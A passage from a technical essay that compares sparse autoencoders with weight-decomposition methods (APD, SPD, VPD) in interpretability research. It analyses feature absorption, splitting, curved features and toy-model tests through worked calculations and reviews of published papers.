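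This remedy may depend on the child being fairly rare. Tied weights also allow a pair of unit-length latents along f₁ − f₂ and f₁ + f₂. This pair reconstructs every input in the example perfectly, and its total activation is √2 whenever the parent is present, with or without the child. For a parent on 10% of tokens, its average sparsity penalty is therefore 0.141. The correct pair's penalty is 0.12 if the child is on 2% of tokens but 0.15 if it is on 5%, so the wrong pair has the lower loss in the second case. This happens when the child is present on more than about 41% of the parent's tokens, well above the 20% in the toy experiments.

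Jin and colleagues keep the encoder and decoder separate and add a penalty instead. Their method, C²R, pairs each latent with the one whose decoder direction is most similar, and adds

ρ² × (‖z₁‖ + ‖z₂‖)

Here ρ is the cosine similarity of the two directions, or zero if that is negative, and ‖z‖ is the square root of a latent's summed squared activations over a batch. Because of the square root, one latent that fires often is penalized less than two that split the same activations. A latent that fires at strength 1 on 100 tokens has a norm of 10, while two that each fire at strength 1 on 50 of those tokens have norms that add up to 14.1. VPD's frequency penalty, by contrast, is lower when two subcomponents split the activations.

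The same penalty discourages absorption if the parent is active enough compared with the child's distinct content. This condition held for 88.1% of the absorbing pairs that Jin and colleagues examined, and the exceptions were mostly weak cases. On Gemma-2-2B, C²R reduced both splitting and absorption compared with a plain BatchTopK SAE, without worsening reconstruction. It also did better than OrtSAE, which only penalises similar decoder directions. The Matryoshka SAE had even less splitting and absorption, but it was the only design tested whose reconstructions made the language model's predictions worse. C²R risks suppressing distinct concepts that have similar directions.

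A third approach builds the hierarchy into the dictionary. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) assigns each child latent to a parent and lets it fire only when the parent does. On GPT-2 small, this design roughly matched the Matryoshka SAE on splitting and absorption and reconstructed activations more accurately, but many of its latents never fired. The comparison again shows that reconstruction is a poor guide to these faults. Matching pursuit SAEs, which choose latents one at a time to reconstruct what the earlier ones missed, had the best reconstruction of the four designs but more splitting and absorption than a plain TopK SAE.

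Requiring a parent latent to fire does not guarantee that it keeps its meaning. One latent in a Tree SAE fired mainly on words about time, such as "weekdays" and "morning". It also fired faintly on "Republican" and "Democrat", so a test that checked only whether it fired would count a latent for political parties as its child. Cao, Nhat and colleagues therefore also require the parent's decoder direction to point towards the child's concept.

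*Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) trains the top-level latents to reconstruct the activation on their own, as in a Matryoshka SAE, and penalises overlap between one latent's encoder direction and another's decoder direction. In the parent and child example, this overlap is (f₁ − δf₂) · (f₂ + δf₁) = δ − δ = 0 for every δ, so any protection against absorption has to come from the separate reconstruction.

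### Why the number of latents still grows

These repairs imply that reconstruction and sparsity are not enough to find the right units. Each adds an assumption about how concepts relate, usually that broad concepts contain narrower ones. Bussmann and colleagues conclude that the faults result from "myopic training objectives" that simple changes can overcome, rather than from anything fundamental to dictionaries.

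For absorption, the measurements mostly support the case that dictionaries can be repaired. The drop from 0.49 to 0.05 is large, although first letters are only one kind of concept. Defenders of parameter components have no comparable measurement, and Goodfire and Sharkey already accept that newer dictionaries may avoid some of the faults.

Proponents of weight decomposition have a better reply on splitting. The usual test counts how many latents are needed to detect a first letter. A dictionary with one latent for all words starting with S and another hundred for particular S-words would get a perfect score. Matryoshka training keeps the broad latent but does not limit how many narrower ones appear beside it, and a wider dictionary can still add more. Proponents claim that in weight decomposition, the number of components in use should stop growing when the analyst supplies more. No test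 of Matryoshka SAEs described here addresses that.

The defender can also object that the cut-offs are another choice the analyst makes. A concept that fits among the first 2,048 latents is protected from narrower concepts that come after it, but that number comes from the analyst, not the network. But VPD's settings are open to a similar objection.

### Splitting as a choice of resolution

If the broad latents survive, the growing number of narrow ones may not be a fault. One latent is enough to tell whether a model recognises base64, but studying how it predicts the next character may require separate latents for letters and digits. On this view, dictionary width sets the level of detail. *Beyond a Bag of Features* similarly describes the Matryoshka loss as a way to capture concepts at several resolutions in one training run.

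Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, found that a dictionary's width does more than set its resolution. The latents of a wide dictionary are not generally finer versions of those in a narrow one, and they do not generally each belong to a single broader latent. The paper addresses whether dictionaries find canonical units, meaning a unique and complete list of concepts that do not divide into simpler ones. One co-author, Sharkey, was working on parameter decomposition at Apollo Research at about the same time.

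To test completeness, they moved latents from one dictionary into another, which they call stitching. They used eight SAEs for layer 8 of GPT-2 small, with widths from 768 to 98,304. The procedure has three steps:

1. For each latent in the wider SAE, find the most similar decoder direction in the narrower one.
2. If the cosine similarity is below 0.7, call the latent novel and add it to the narrower SAE.
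3. Otherwise call it a reconstruction latent, and swap it in for the similar latents in the narrower SAE.

Adding a novel latent usually improved the reconstruction, so the narrower SAE had been missing some information. Adding a reconstruction latent without removing its counterparts usually made the reconstruction worse, because it then included the same information twice. The 0.7 threshold came from exploratory analysis, and for two Gemma Scope SAEs a threshold of 0.4 worked better.

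Of the 1,536 latents in the second-narrowest SAE, 657 had no close match among the 768 in the narrowest. One of them fired on the phrase "make sure", and its nearest match had a similarity of about 0.3. On tokens where it fired, the narrower SAE's error was 0.59 higher than elsewhere, compared with 0.29 higher for the wider SAE. Adding all 657 to the narrower SAE reduced its error by almost 10%. When Leask and colleagues compared SAEs of the same width, 94% of latents had a close match, so chance differences between training runs probably do not explain most of the 657.

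A narrow dictionary therefore leaves out some of the concepts in a wide one, as well as representing others more coarsely. An analyst who chooses a narrow dictionary to get an overview will miss the omitted concepts. This also favours wider dictionaries, since not all of their extra latents come from splitting.

Other latents in the wider SAEs resembled several latents in the narrower one. Leask and colleagues attribute this to the sparsity penalty, which is lower when a combination of concepts has its own latent. A latent for "blue square", for example, is a finer version of both "blue" and "square", so the latents do not form a tree in which each finer latent belongs to a single coarser one.

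### Taking latents apart

Leask and colleagues then tested whether latents divide into simpler parts. They trained a second SAE on the 49,152 decoder directions of a wide SAE, as if the directions were activations. This meta-SAE had 2,304 latents, called meta-latents, and used about four of them for each direction. It explained 55% of the variance of the decoder directions.

The latent for Albert Einstein, for example, broke down into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E. To check the meta-latents' descriptions, Leask and colleagues asked a language model to use them to pick the latent they belonged to from five options. It was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar width. When the researchers replaced the meta-latents' directions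 with the closest ones from such an SAE, the meta-SAE worked almost as well.

The capital E in the breakdown of the Einstein latent looks like absorption, because the latent for "short" similarly contained some of the "starts with S" direction. But a meta-SAE examines only what latents write, so it can't show whether a general latent for words starting with E fails to activate on "Einstein". The breakdown also leaves 45% of the variance unexplained, some of which may be specific to each latent. A meta-SAE is also a sparse dictionary whose width someone has to choose, so its meta-latents are not necessarily the simplest parts either.

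Matryoshka training reduces this overlap between latents but leaves much of it. Bussmann and colleagues found that meta-SAEs explained 42% of the variance of a Matryoshka SAE's decoder directions, compared with 55% for a BatchTopK SAE.

Leask and colleagues recommend trying several dictionary widths and choosing one that suits the task, while looking for other methods that might find canonical units. In their tests, the best width was hard to predict. When they used single latents to classify text from eight datasets, accuracy varied with width in a different way for each dataset.

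Following this advice means giving up on using a dictionary to find out how many concepts a network has. The advice works well when the analyst can measure success, as in classification with labelled examples. It is less helpful to someone looking for an unknown mechanism behind deceptive answers, who can't tell which width shows it best. A defender of parameter components would say that the units should match the network's mechanisms, so "punctuation" is the right unit if one mechanism handles all punctuation, and "comma" is if commas are handled separately. That would be an advantage, but parameter decomposition has not fully achieved it, because its penalties and the rule for grouping subcomponents also affect the size of the units.

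### Curved features

The zoom-level view also holds only if splitting follows distinctions someone might care about. But some concepts vary continuously, and their activations lie on a curve or surface instead of along one direction. Days of the week, for example, form a loop. A dictionary can represent such a shape with many latents that each cover a small part of it.

In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath trained SAEs on points from a circle and found that the loss kept falling slowly as they added latents, up to dozens. On hollow spheres in more dimensions, it was still falling at 10,000 latents. An SAE can therefore use latents on a common shape like these instead of on rare concepts. In one simulation with a single such shape among simple features, a dictionary with 100 million latents found only 3 million features.

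They also derive a formula for the case where every feature is curved. Let the i-th most common feature have a frequency proportional to i^−(1+α), and let its loss fall as n^−β when it has n latents. If β is smaller than α, the number of features found grows with the dictionary width N as

N^((1+β)/(1+α))

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, the exponent is 0.7, so a dictionary ten times as wide finds only five times as many features. As the dictionary widens, a growing share of its latents cover features that other latents already cover.

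Real dictionaries may not behave this way. When Michaud and colleagues let the feature's strength vary, which they consider more realistic, the loss stopped falling at about two latents per dimension, or four for a circle. This is probably because a latent needs a threshold to respond only to a narrow range of directions, and the right threshold depends on the strength. A latent that fires within 15° of its direction at strength 1 would fire within 61° at strength 2 and not at all at 0.9. They also found few latents with nearly identical decoder directions in Gemma Scope dictionaries, which is further evidence against extreme crowding. They leave open whether real dictionaries have this problem.

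Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, found a milder version in Llama-3.1-8B. They compared five SAE designs, including Matryoshka, on concepts such as years, colours, temperatures and days of the week. A few latents could in principle span the space that contains each concept's shape, but the dictionaries spread each shape over a larger number of partly redundant latents. For the concept of years, most designs had some latents that fired on years with the same final digit and others that followed the decade. Moving an activation along some of these shapes changed the model's output smoothly, so the model appears to use the whole shape.

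Bhalla and colleagues suggest grouping latents after training according to which ones fire together and which exclude each other. This recovered groups for temperature, colours and political bias, but they call it a workaround because latents that respond to several things blur the groups. In their results, Matryoshka SAEs also fragmented the curves, which limits how much nested training can be claimed to repair. Both papers on curved features come mainly from researchers at Goodfire, the company behind SPD and VPD, although from different teams.

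Decomposing a network's weights avoids splitting a curve of inputs into many subcomponents only where the network treats the whole curve alike. The identity matrix, for example, needs only two subcomponents even when its inputs form a circle. But if a model has stored a separate fact about each day of the week, a faithful decomposition of its weights may need seven subcomponents too.

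## Whether the ablation requirement rules out absorption

Sparse dictionaries need something extra, such as nested training, to keep a general latent firing where a more specific one fires. Weight decomposition would not need this if the ablation requirement already prevented absorption. The requirement might seem to prevent it, because random masks would often switch the general subcomponent for "starts with S" back on for the word "short", and the output would then contain the "starts with S" information twice.

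This argument assumes that the general subcomponent still reads something on "short". *Making sense of parameter space decomposition* (2025), an introduction to SPD, lists two cases in which removing a subcomponent doesn't change the output. Either the activation contains nothing along the subcomponent's read direction, or what the subcomponent writes has no later effect, as when a query subcomponent in an attention layer writes a signal that no key matches. The read directions are learned, so training can adjust the general subcomponent's direction until its reading on "short" is exactly zero, and then masking it there doesn't change the output.

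A short calculation suggests that this lowers the training loss. No published paper appears to contain or rebut the calculation, so each step is shown below for readers to check.

### An absorbed split that passes every ablation

Suppose a weight matrix W handles a parent concept and a child concept, whose directions v_p and v_c are perpendicular and have length 1. The matrix writes w for the parent and c for the child:

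W = w v_pᵀ + c v_cᵀ

The child appears only with the parent, so the activation is v_p when the parent is alone and v_p + v_c when both are present. Here are two ways to split the matrix:

plain: P = w v_pᵀ and C = c v_cᵀ

absorbed: P′ = w (v_p − v_c)ᵀ and C′ = (w + c) v_cᵀ

The absorbed pieces also add up to W, because the −w v_cᵀ in P′ cancels the extra w v_cᵀ in C′. The pieces read the following amounts:

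| Input | Share of tokens | P and C read | P′ and C′ read | Output of either split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v_p (parent alone) | 8% | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 | w |
| v_p + v_c (both) | 2% | 1 and 1 | 0 and 1 | w + c |
| neither | 90% | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 |

In the absorbed split, any piece that an input does not need already outputs zero, so masking it changes nothing. Neither random masks nor the worst masks that VPD's adversary could find therefore cause any error. The absorbed split also has a lower minimality loss, because the average number of pieces needed per token falls from 0.10 + 0.02 = 0.12 to 0.08 + 0.02 = 0.10.

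Absorption also lowers VPD's frequency penalty, because P′ is used less often than P. In a batch of 32,768 tokens, the penalty falls from 1.36 to 1.10. With the penalty weights that the VPD group used, the two penalties together fall by 19%, from 0.000160 to 0.000130. The rest of the loss doesn't change, so VPD's training loss is lower for the absorbed split.

In the VPD paper, Bushnaq and colleagues justify the ablation requirement on the grounds that explanations of single inputs should combine. The absorbed split also has this property. P′ alone explains a token with just the parent, C′ alone explains a token with both concepts, and the two together give the right output on each. The importances are also easy to predict, because in SPD each predictor's only input is what its own subcomponent reads, and P′ reads 1 where the output needs it and 0 elsewhere.

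### How this compares with absorption in a dictionary

Absorption can also be partial. For any δ from 0 to 1, these two pieces add up to W:

P_δ = w (v_p − δv_c)ᵀ

C_δ = (c + δw) v_cᵀ

If w = v_p and c = v_c, the pieces' read and write directions are the encoder and decoder directions in Chanin and colleagues' proof that sparsity favors absorption in SAEs. W then returns every activation in the plane of v_p and v_c unchanged, as an SAE is trained to do. The SAE in the proof reconstructs its inputs perfectly at every δ because its pieces add up to this same map, so requiring the pieces to add up to the weights can't exclude absorption.

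The two methods differ when the child sometimes appears without its parent. In an SAE, the child latent then wrongly writes some of the parent direction, and the parent latent can't cancel it because the ReLU prevents negative activations. A subcomponent's activation can be negative. When the child appears alone, C′ writes w + c, while P′ reads −1 and writes −w, so the output is still exactly c, although producing it takes one extra subcomponent.

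Full absorption therefore reduces the average number of pieces whenever the child appears with the parent more often than without it. Suppose the child appears with the parent on 1.9% of tokens and alone on 0.1%, while the parent is still on 10% of tokens. The absorbed split then needs 0.102 pieces per token, and the plain split needs 0.12. In this respect, tokens where the child appears without the parent are less of an obstacle to absorption in weights than in dictionaries.

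### From absorption to splitting

The same trick can remove a parent altogether. Suppose every maths token is about either algebra or geometry, never both, and the matrix writes something for maths in general and something for each branch:

W = w_m v_mᵀ + w_a v_aᵀ + w_g v_gᵀ

The activation is v_m + v_a for algebra and v_m + v_g for geometry, where the three directions are again perpendicular and of length 1. One can replace the three natural pieces with these:

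algebra: (w_m + w_a) v_aᵀ

geometry: (w_m + w_g) v_gᵀ

remainder: w_m (v_m − v_a − v_g)ᵀ

The pieces add up to W, and the remainder comes to 1 − 1 = 0 on every maths token. Each of these tokens now needs one piece instead of two. If 10% of tokens are maths tokens, the average number of pieces needed per token falls from 0.20 to 0.10.

The general piece has split into two narrower ones, as in a dictionary. But the number of subcomponents in use falls from three to two, because the remainder is never important. Counting them could therefore miss this kind of splitting.

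The remainder resembles the compensator in the example where eight splinters replaced the identity matrix, but the ablation requirement penalizes only the compensator. The splinters all read from the same plane, so their outputs overlapped and the excess had to be cancelled. Algebra and geometry have their own directions, so the pieces can read them separately without producing any excess. The requirement therefore penalizes splits within a single read subspace but allows splits along directions that the network already separates.

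The number of dimensions in the network's activation space limits the number of such splits. Suppose several pieces each give 1 on their own type of input and 0 on all the others. If the activation for one type were a linear combination of the activations for the rest, its piece would give 0 on its own input too. The activations must therefore be linearly independent, so there can be no more of them than the space has dimensions. In the model that VPD decomposed, the residual stream has 768 dimensions. Superposition can raise this limit if later steps remove small false signals. Training the decomposition on more text can't raise it, whereas more text can increase the number of latents in Dorrell's ideal dictionary. Even without superposition, the limit would still allow what might be one general mechanism to be split into as many as 768 pieces.

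### What could prevent absorption

In these examples, every concept is either fully present or absent, but real concepts vary in strength. If the parent has strength s on a token with the child, P′ reads s − 1 instead of zero and may have to stay on to correct the output. How often this happens depends on how much the parent matters. Suppose that leaving the parent's whole contribution to random masks would add 100 times as much to the loss as marking it important. If s varies around 1 with a standard deviation of 0.1, absorption saves about 48% of what it would save with constant strengths. With a standard deviation of 0.5, it saves only about 11%. These figures assume a normal distribution, importances of 0 or 1, and a loss proportional to the squared error. If the parent and child become stronger and weaker together, P′ still reads zero and absorption saves as much as it would with constant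 strengths.

Absorption also doesn't reduce the number of pieces needed unless the output depends on both concepts. Suppose the task is to spell "short", so that only "starts with S" matters. The plain split then needs the parent piece and the absorbed split needs the child piece, which is one piece each. But if an earlier matrix writes v_p and v_c with separate subcomponents, the absorbed split needs both of them, because C′ also relies on v_c, while the plain split needs only the one that writes v_p. This brings the total to three pieces for the absorbed split, compared with two for the plain split.

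The ablation requirement does protect against absorption. VPD masks a random selection of matrices at each position, and its adversary can act on all of them, so training would detect the dependence on v_c. The protection is weaker for concepts that come straight from the embedding, the table that turns each token into its first activation, because VPD does not decompose that table. In early layers, the first letter of a word is probably such a concept.

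Interference may be an even greater obstacle. Under superposition, an unrelated concept produces small false readings along v_p and v_c. P′ reads both directions, so it picks up more of this noise than P does. If w and c are perpendicular and have length 1, and the false readings are independent, the expected squared error under random masks is 25% higher for the absorbed pair than for the plain pair. The extra error affects the 90% of tokens that contain neither concept, while absorption saves a piece on only 2%.

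With random directions in 768 dimensions and one unrelated concept per token, this extra error outweighs the saving if leaving the parent to random masks increases the loss by more than about 34 times the penalty for marking it important. The saving shrinks as the child becomes rarer, but the extra error does not. In this simple model, a child that appears on fewer than about one token in 1,700 is never worth absorbing, because any parent important enough to be marked important would cause too much interference. Individual words such as "short" may well be that rare.

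Real interference could be weaker than this because later nonlinear steps remove some of it, and absorption would then be worthwhile for rarer child features too. It could also be stronger. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes one feature of a language model for which interference is similar in size to the intended connections.

### Whether training would find the absorbed split

Even if full absorption would lower the loss, training may not reach it. Partial absorption may lower the loss only slightly, because a parent piece that still contributes half of its usual amount can be nearly as necessary as before. An SAE's L1 penalty, by contrast, falls steadily as the parent latent fires more weakly.

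The reward depends on the exponent p in the minimality loss. VPD lowers p steadily from 2 to 0.4 during training, because high values are easier to optimise and low values come closer to counting the pieces in use. The following table shows the lowest loss from the parent piece on a token with the child, for a parent that matters as much as in the example with varying strengths. This loss includes the minimality penalty and the expected error from random masks, and is scaled so that the penalty for full importance is 1.

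| Degree of absorption δ | Cost at p = 2 | Cost at p = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

At p = 0.4, absorption barely lowers the penalty until it is nearly complete, so training that starts from the plain split might never leave it. At p = 2, each step towards absorption lowers the penalty, though only slightly at first. VPD trains with p above 1 for the first five-eighths of its run, which gives absorption time to develop. It also starts from random subcomponents, so it doesn't have to pass through the plain split. The penalty's shape may therefore slow absorption, but it's unlikely to prevent it reliably.

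### Whether the absorbed split is wrong

A defender of parameter decomposition could accept all of this and reply that the absorbed split is equally true, since both splits describe the same matrix exactly. On the token "short", the matrix maps v_p + v_c to w + c, and nothing in the training data shows whether w came from the parent direction or the child direction. Each split also correctly predicts the effect of deleting one of its pieces. Deleting P removes the parent's output everywhere. Deleting P′ removes it only on tokens without the child, so the network still identifies "short" as starting with S but no longer does this for other words. Both deletions are possible edits to the real weights.

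The reply is right about faithfulness, but it doesn't help someone who wants to use a subcomponent as a detector. Like the dictionary latent that misses "short", P′ has gaps that can't be found by looking only at the tokens on which it is important.

The two splits also differ on inputs outside the training data. If the child appears without the parent, the plain split needs one piece and the absorbed split needs two. This is some reason to prefer the plain split as an account of what the network would do on such inputs.

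Cao and colleagues propose removing a concept from the activation and measuring how much the importance of each piece changes, which could distinguish the plain split from the absorbed one. Removing the parent from v_p + v_c makes P unimportant in the plain split and makes P′ important in the absorbed split, because P′ then reads −1. Removing the child changes the importance of only C in the plain split, but of both pieces in the absorbed split. The plain split therefore has two such effects and the absorbed split has three. Their ideal training objective penalizes these effects, so it would favour the plain split here.

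They don't train with this objective because testing every pair of concept and subcomponent would take far too much computation. The objective also requires a list of concepts, which they take from a sparse dictionary. If the dictionary has already absorbed "starts with S" into its latent for "short", removing its "starts with S" latent would have no effect on that word.

Another possible remedy is to penalize the size of the pieces in use. In the example with w and c perpendicular and of length 1, the plain pieces have size 1 and the absorbed pieces have size √2, or about 1.41. The average total size in use is 0.12 for the plain split and 0.14 for the absorbed one, so the ranking reverses in favor of the plain split. APD penalized a measure of its components' size to keep their rank low. Bushnaq and colleagues dropped this penalty in SPD because its subcomponents already have rank one. No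 one has tested whether restoring it would reduce absorption in a real network, and the penalty could also discourage large subcomponents that are correct.

### No direct measurements yet

No published study appears to have measured absorption in parameter components. The VPD paper tests reconstruction, interpretability and splitting, but not absorption. Replying to a reader of the forum post on VPD, Bushnaq and colleagues said they expected trouble separating circuits that the network uses on nearly every token or always uses together. Absorption would be a third kind of failure, since it can affect a parent feature that often appears without its child feature.

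Some examples from the decomposed language model suggest that absorption is not complete. In the key matrix of one attention layer, Bushnaq and colleagues found a subcomponent that activates on words that often come before forms of "to be", such as "there" and "it", and another that activates only on "it". In the same matrix, one subcomponent activates on punctuation, spaces, brackets and newlines, while another activates only on newlines and markers for the end of a text. If the specific subcomponents had fully absorbed the general ones, the general ones should not activate on "it" or on newlines. But they chose these examples to show that subcomponents are interpretable, and such short descriptions would not show whether a general subcomponent fails to activate on a few words.

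The usual tests of interpretability would not reveal them either. In one common test, a language model sees several examples that activate a unit and one that does not, and must pick out the odd one. P′ could get a perfect score, because everything that activates it starts with S. Cao and colleagues also measure the overlap between the tokens that activate different components, and treat less overlap as better. In the example with 8% and 2% of tokens, the plain pieces have an overlap of 0.2 and the absorbed pieces have none, so the absorbed pieces score better on this measure.

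Their own method may inherit absorption from its dictionary. Each subcomponent is active only when its matching latent fires, so if the "starts with S" latent does not fire on "short", the subcomponent is inactive too. They train the dictionary with a Matryoshka loss, which should reduce the problem, but they don't report an absorption rate.

Researchers could test for absorption directly by adapting Chanin and colleagues' measurement. They would choose a concept with known labels, find the subcomponents that are generally important for it, and look for inputs where a more specific subcomponent is important instead. Identifying first letters may be too hard for VPD's small language model, but types of brackets or punctuation could work. Running the same test on transcoders for the same model would show whether subcomponents have less absorption.

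The weights could help find candidate cases of absorption. In the absorbed split, the read directions of P′ and C′ have a cosine similarity of −0.71, while their write directions have a similarity of +0.71 if w and c are perpendicular. In the plain split, both similarities are zero. Chanin and colleagues suggest looking for a similar mismatch between the encoder and decoder of an SAE, though they warn that it can have other causes. Someone with a finished VPD decomposition could search it for pairs like P′ and C′ without labels, then check whether the general subcomponent becomes unimportant whenever the specific one is in use. If the calculation about interference is roughly right, most absorbed children should be common concepts, not rare words.

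## Whether toy models with known mechanisms bear the claim out

Researchers who design a small network's task can often work out which mechanisms the trained network should contain. A decomposition that returns more pieces than there are mechanisms has split at least one of them. In several such tests run by the methods' developers, SPD mostly returned the expected number of pieces, while APD sometimes did not.

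### An identity matrix in the hidden layer

The most direct test is in the SPD paper. Bushnaq and colleagues took the pentagon network, which squeezes five features into two dimensions and then rebuilds them, and inserted a 2×2 identity matrix between the two steps:

x̂ = ReLU(Wᵀ I W x + b)

Each feature is present on 5% of inputs, independently of the others, and its strength is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. An input uses only the columns of W for the features it contains, but uses the whole identity matrix whenever any feature is present. The correct decomposition therefore has five rank-one pieces for W and two for the identity matrix, since a rank-two matrix needs at least two.

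SPD found this answer. It had 20 subcomponents for W, but 15 shrank to almost nothing. The other five pointed in the same directions as the columns of W (cosine similarity 1.000) and had, on average, 99.2% of the columns' length. Two subcomponents made up the identity matrix. In a larger version, with 40 features in 10 dimensions, SPD found 40 subcomponents for W and 10 for the identity matrix. The directions again matched, and the lengths were about 3% too large.

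A transcoder trained on the identity layer could keep lowering its error by adding latents. About 2% of inputs contain two or more features and can point in any direction between the corners of the pentagon, so each extra latent could cover another of those directions. The SPD paper reports no transcoder for this network, so it doesn't test this half of the comparison.

A rough calculation shows why SPD did not split the layer in the same way. Suppose it had used five splinters, one per corner, and a compensator of −1.5I. An input with one feature would then need one piece instead of two, which would lower the loss by 0.003 at the minimality weight that Bushnaq and colleagues used. But if the columns of W have length 1, random masks would add an average squared error of about 0.05 per output before the final ReLU. That is more than ten times the reduction, so the split would raise the total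 loss even if the ReLU removed most of the error. SPD's result is therefore what the ablation requirement predicts.

The paper describes only one supply of subcomponents for each network, so these runs do not show how the count responds to a larger supply. Bushnaq and colleagues say in the VPD paper that the count stayed flat in every toy model they decomposed with SPD or VPD. The claim that weight decomposition avoids splitting began with the APD paper, but APD failed to find the right pieces in the identity network.

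### A hundred functions in fifty neurons

Braun and colleagues designed a harder network, which they call a model of compressed computation. It has 100 input features, each present 1% of the time with a value between −1 and 1. For each feature xᵢ, the network should output xᵢ + ReLU(xᵢ). A fixed random matrix maps the features into a residual stream of 1,000 dimensions, and a single MLP with only 50 neurons has to compute the 100 ReLU functions. If each neuron computed one function, the network would ignore half of them. The trained network spreads each function over several neurons and gets a lower error than it would with one function per neuron.

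Braun and colleagues gave APD 130 components, because some tend to die out during training. It learned one component for each of the 100 functions, each containing part of both the MLP's input matrix and its output matrix. SPD also split the input matrix into 100 pieces, but it split the output matrix into only 50, and a single feature made many of those 50 important at once. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore treat them as one block.

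The right answer in this case wasn't really known in advance, and Bushnaq and colleagues decided on it partly by using the method under test. They write that they had been unsure whether the output matrix contained one mechanism per function or a single mechanism that carries all the neurons' outputs back to the residual stream. The APD paper had concluded the first, but SPD's result persuaded them of the second. They add that SPD reproduces the network's weights more closely and better fits a theory that was still unpublished.

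The network's dimensions give a separate reason to prefer SPD's decomposition. The 100 features enter the network along 100 independent directions, so 100 pieces of the input matrix can each respond to one feature alone. The neurons' outputs have only 50 dimensions, so 100 different output patterns can't all be independent. If the output matrix were split into 100 pieces, one per function, their responses would overlap, and no later ReLU would remove the false signals. Random masks during training penalise such a split, but APD did not use them.

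The same geometry makes the result for the input matrix less informative. With these inputs, splitting almost any input matrix into one piece per feature would incur the lowest penalty, whatever the network did with the matrix's output. Bushnaq and colleagues also gave SPD exactly 100 subcomponents for this matrix, so it could not have used more than the expected number.

*Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (Bhagat et al., 2025), co-written by APD co-author Stefan Heimersheim, also raises some doubt about what the network computes. It attributes the network's surprisingly low error to an unintended effect of the random embedding, which slightly mixes the features in a way the network exploits. When Bhagat and colleagues removed the mixing, the advantage disappeared. The network may therefore not compute 100 separate functions as its designers intended,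 which weakens its value as a test with known mechanisms.

### How APD's top-k setting changed the count

Bushnaq and colleagues blame APD's 100-way split of the output matrix on a poorly chosen top-k setting. This setting fixes the average number of components APD switches on per input in a batch, and Braun and colleagues set it to 1.28.

This leaves no room for a shared output block. Inputs contain one feature on average, so components for the individual functions take up 1.00 of the 1.28. The 63% of inputs with at least one feature would also need the block, which would raise the total to 1.63. APD could stay within the limit by giving each function's component its own share of the output matrix. The simplicity loss also favoured this solution, because it penalises active components for their rank and the block has rank 50.

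The setting also affected how APD divided functions among components. Braun and colleagues chose 1.28 so that a batch would almost never contain more features than active components. Most batches therefore had more active components than they needed, and APD spread some functions over several components. When the researchers allowed only one active component on inputs with a single feature, the error became large for a noticeable share of the functions. When they retrained with a setting of 1, fewer functions were spread over several components, but more components implemented two functions.

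So a weight decomposition can split a mechanism, and changing one APD setting shifted the result between splitting and merging on the same network. Braun and colleagues found a partial remedy in a two-layer version of the network. When they restricted each component to rank one within each matrix, components stopped combining functions, and the spreading almost disappeared even at 1.28.

Braun and colleagues also checked whether unneeded components could be removed after training, although APD had not trained for this. They switched off half of the components at random but kept those for the features present. The error usually rose only a little, but it rose more when a removed component also held part of the computation for a feature that was present.

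### The minimality penalty and a later correction

SPD has no top-k setting, but the weight of its minimality loss can also change the count. Bushnaq and colleagues varied it on the compressed-computation network and recorded which subcomponents were important when a single feature was present at a strength of 0.75:

| Minimality weight | Input matrix | Output matrix |
|---|---|---|
| Too low | Several subcomponents important for the same feature | Not described |
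| Well chosen (0.00001) | One subcomponent per feature | 50 subcomponents acting as one block |
| Too high | Importances far below 1 | Roughly one subcomponent per feature |

At the highest weights, SPD split the output block much as APD had. Many of the pieces also had a small importance for other features, and the reconstruction losses were high, so an analyst would probably notice the problem in this network. Bushnaq and colleagues recommend checking that at least some importances reach 1 on most inputs, and lowering the weight if they do not.

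They say any minimality weight just above zero should produce the right decomposition in an idealised case, where training is noise-free, numerical precision is unlimited and unused mechanisms have no effect on the output. In networks with superposition, unused mechanisms interfere with the output, so the weight has to be large enough for SPD to ignore the interference but small enough to keep real mechanisms whole.

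The VPD paper later traced much of the splitting at high weights to SPD's negative causal importances. SPD converts its predictor's raw output into an importance that is nominally between 0 and 1. Setting every negative output to 0 would have left training with no signal to revive a subcomponent that had been wrongly switched off, so SPD multiplied negative outputs by 0.01 instead. A raw output of −100 therefore became an importance of −1, and the random mask could fall anywhere between −1 and 1. The minimality loss counted negative importances as zero, so it did not penalize them.

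The VPD paper says that negative masks caused instabilities but does not explain why they led to splitting. The masks may have let unneeded pieces cancel one another. Suppose ten unneeded pieces each add 0.1 of the correct output. With masks between 0 and 1, they add 0.5 on average, and the expected squared error is 0.26. With masks between −1 and 1, they add nothing on average, and the error falls to 0.03. The pieces would then no longer add up exactly to the original weights, but SPD penalises this mismatch rather than forbidding it.

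VPD stops its masks at zero and passes the training signal separately. Bushnaq and colleagues report that the splitting "largely disappears" with this change, which supports their view that a faulty version of the ablation requirement caused it. They give no new counts, however, so it is unclear how much splitting remains or how high the weight can go before the splitting returns.

### Deeper networks and random seeds

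Versions of the compressed-computation network with two and three MLP layers are a better test of surplus capacity, because SPD had four or five times as many subcomponents as it needed for the input matrices:

| MLP layers | Neurons | Functions | Subcomponents supplied per matrix | Input matrices | Output matrices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 100 | 100 | 100 components | One block of rank 50 |
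| 2 | 50 | 100 | 400 | 100 components | One block of rank 50 |
| 3 | 51 | 102 | 500 | 102 components | One block of rank 51 |

In the deeper networks, each function uses neurons in every layer, and the components also span the layers. APD had earlier decomposed a two-layer network with 200 components, though more of them combined two functions than in the one-layer network. It worked poorly on networks with more than two layers.

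These results depend on the random seed, which sets the starting values for training. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that some starting values are unfavourable. They give no counts for the less successful runs, so the table shows that SPD can leave a large surplus unused, but not how reliably it does so. In the simpler pentagon network without the identity matrix, the results were stable across seeds.

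### Small transformers

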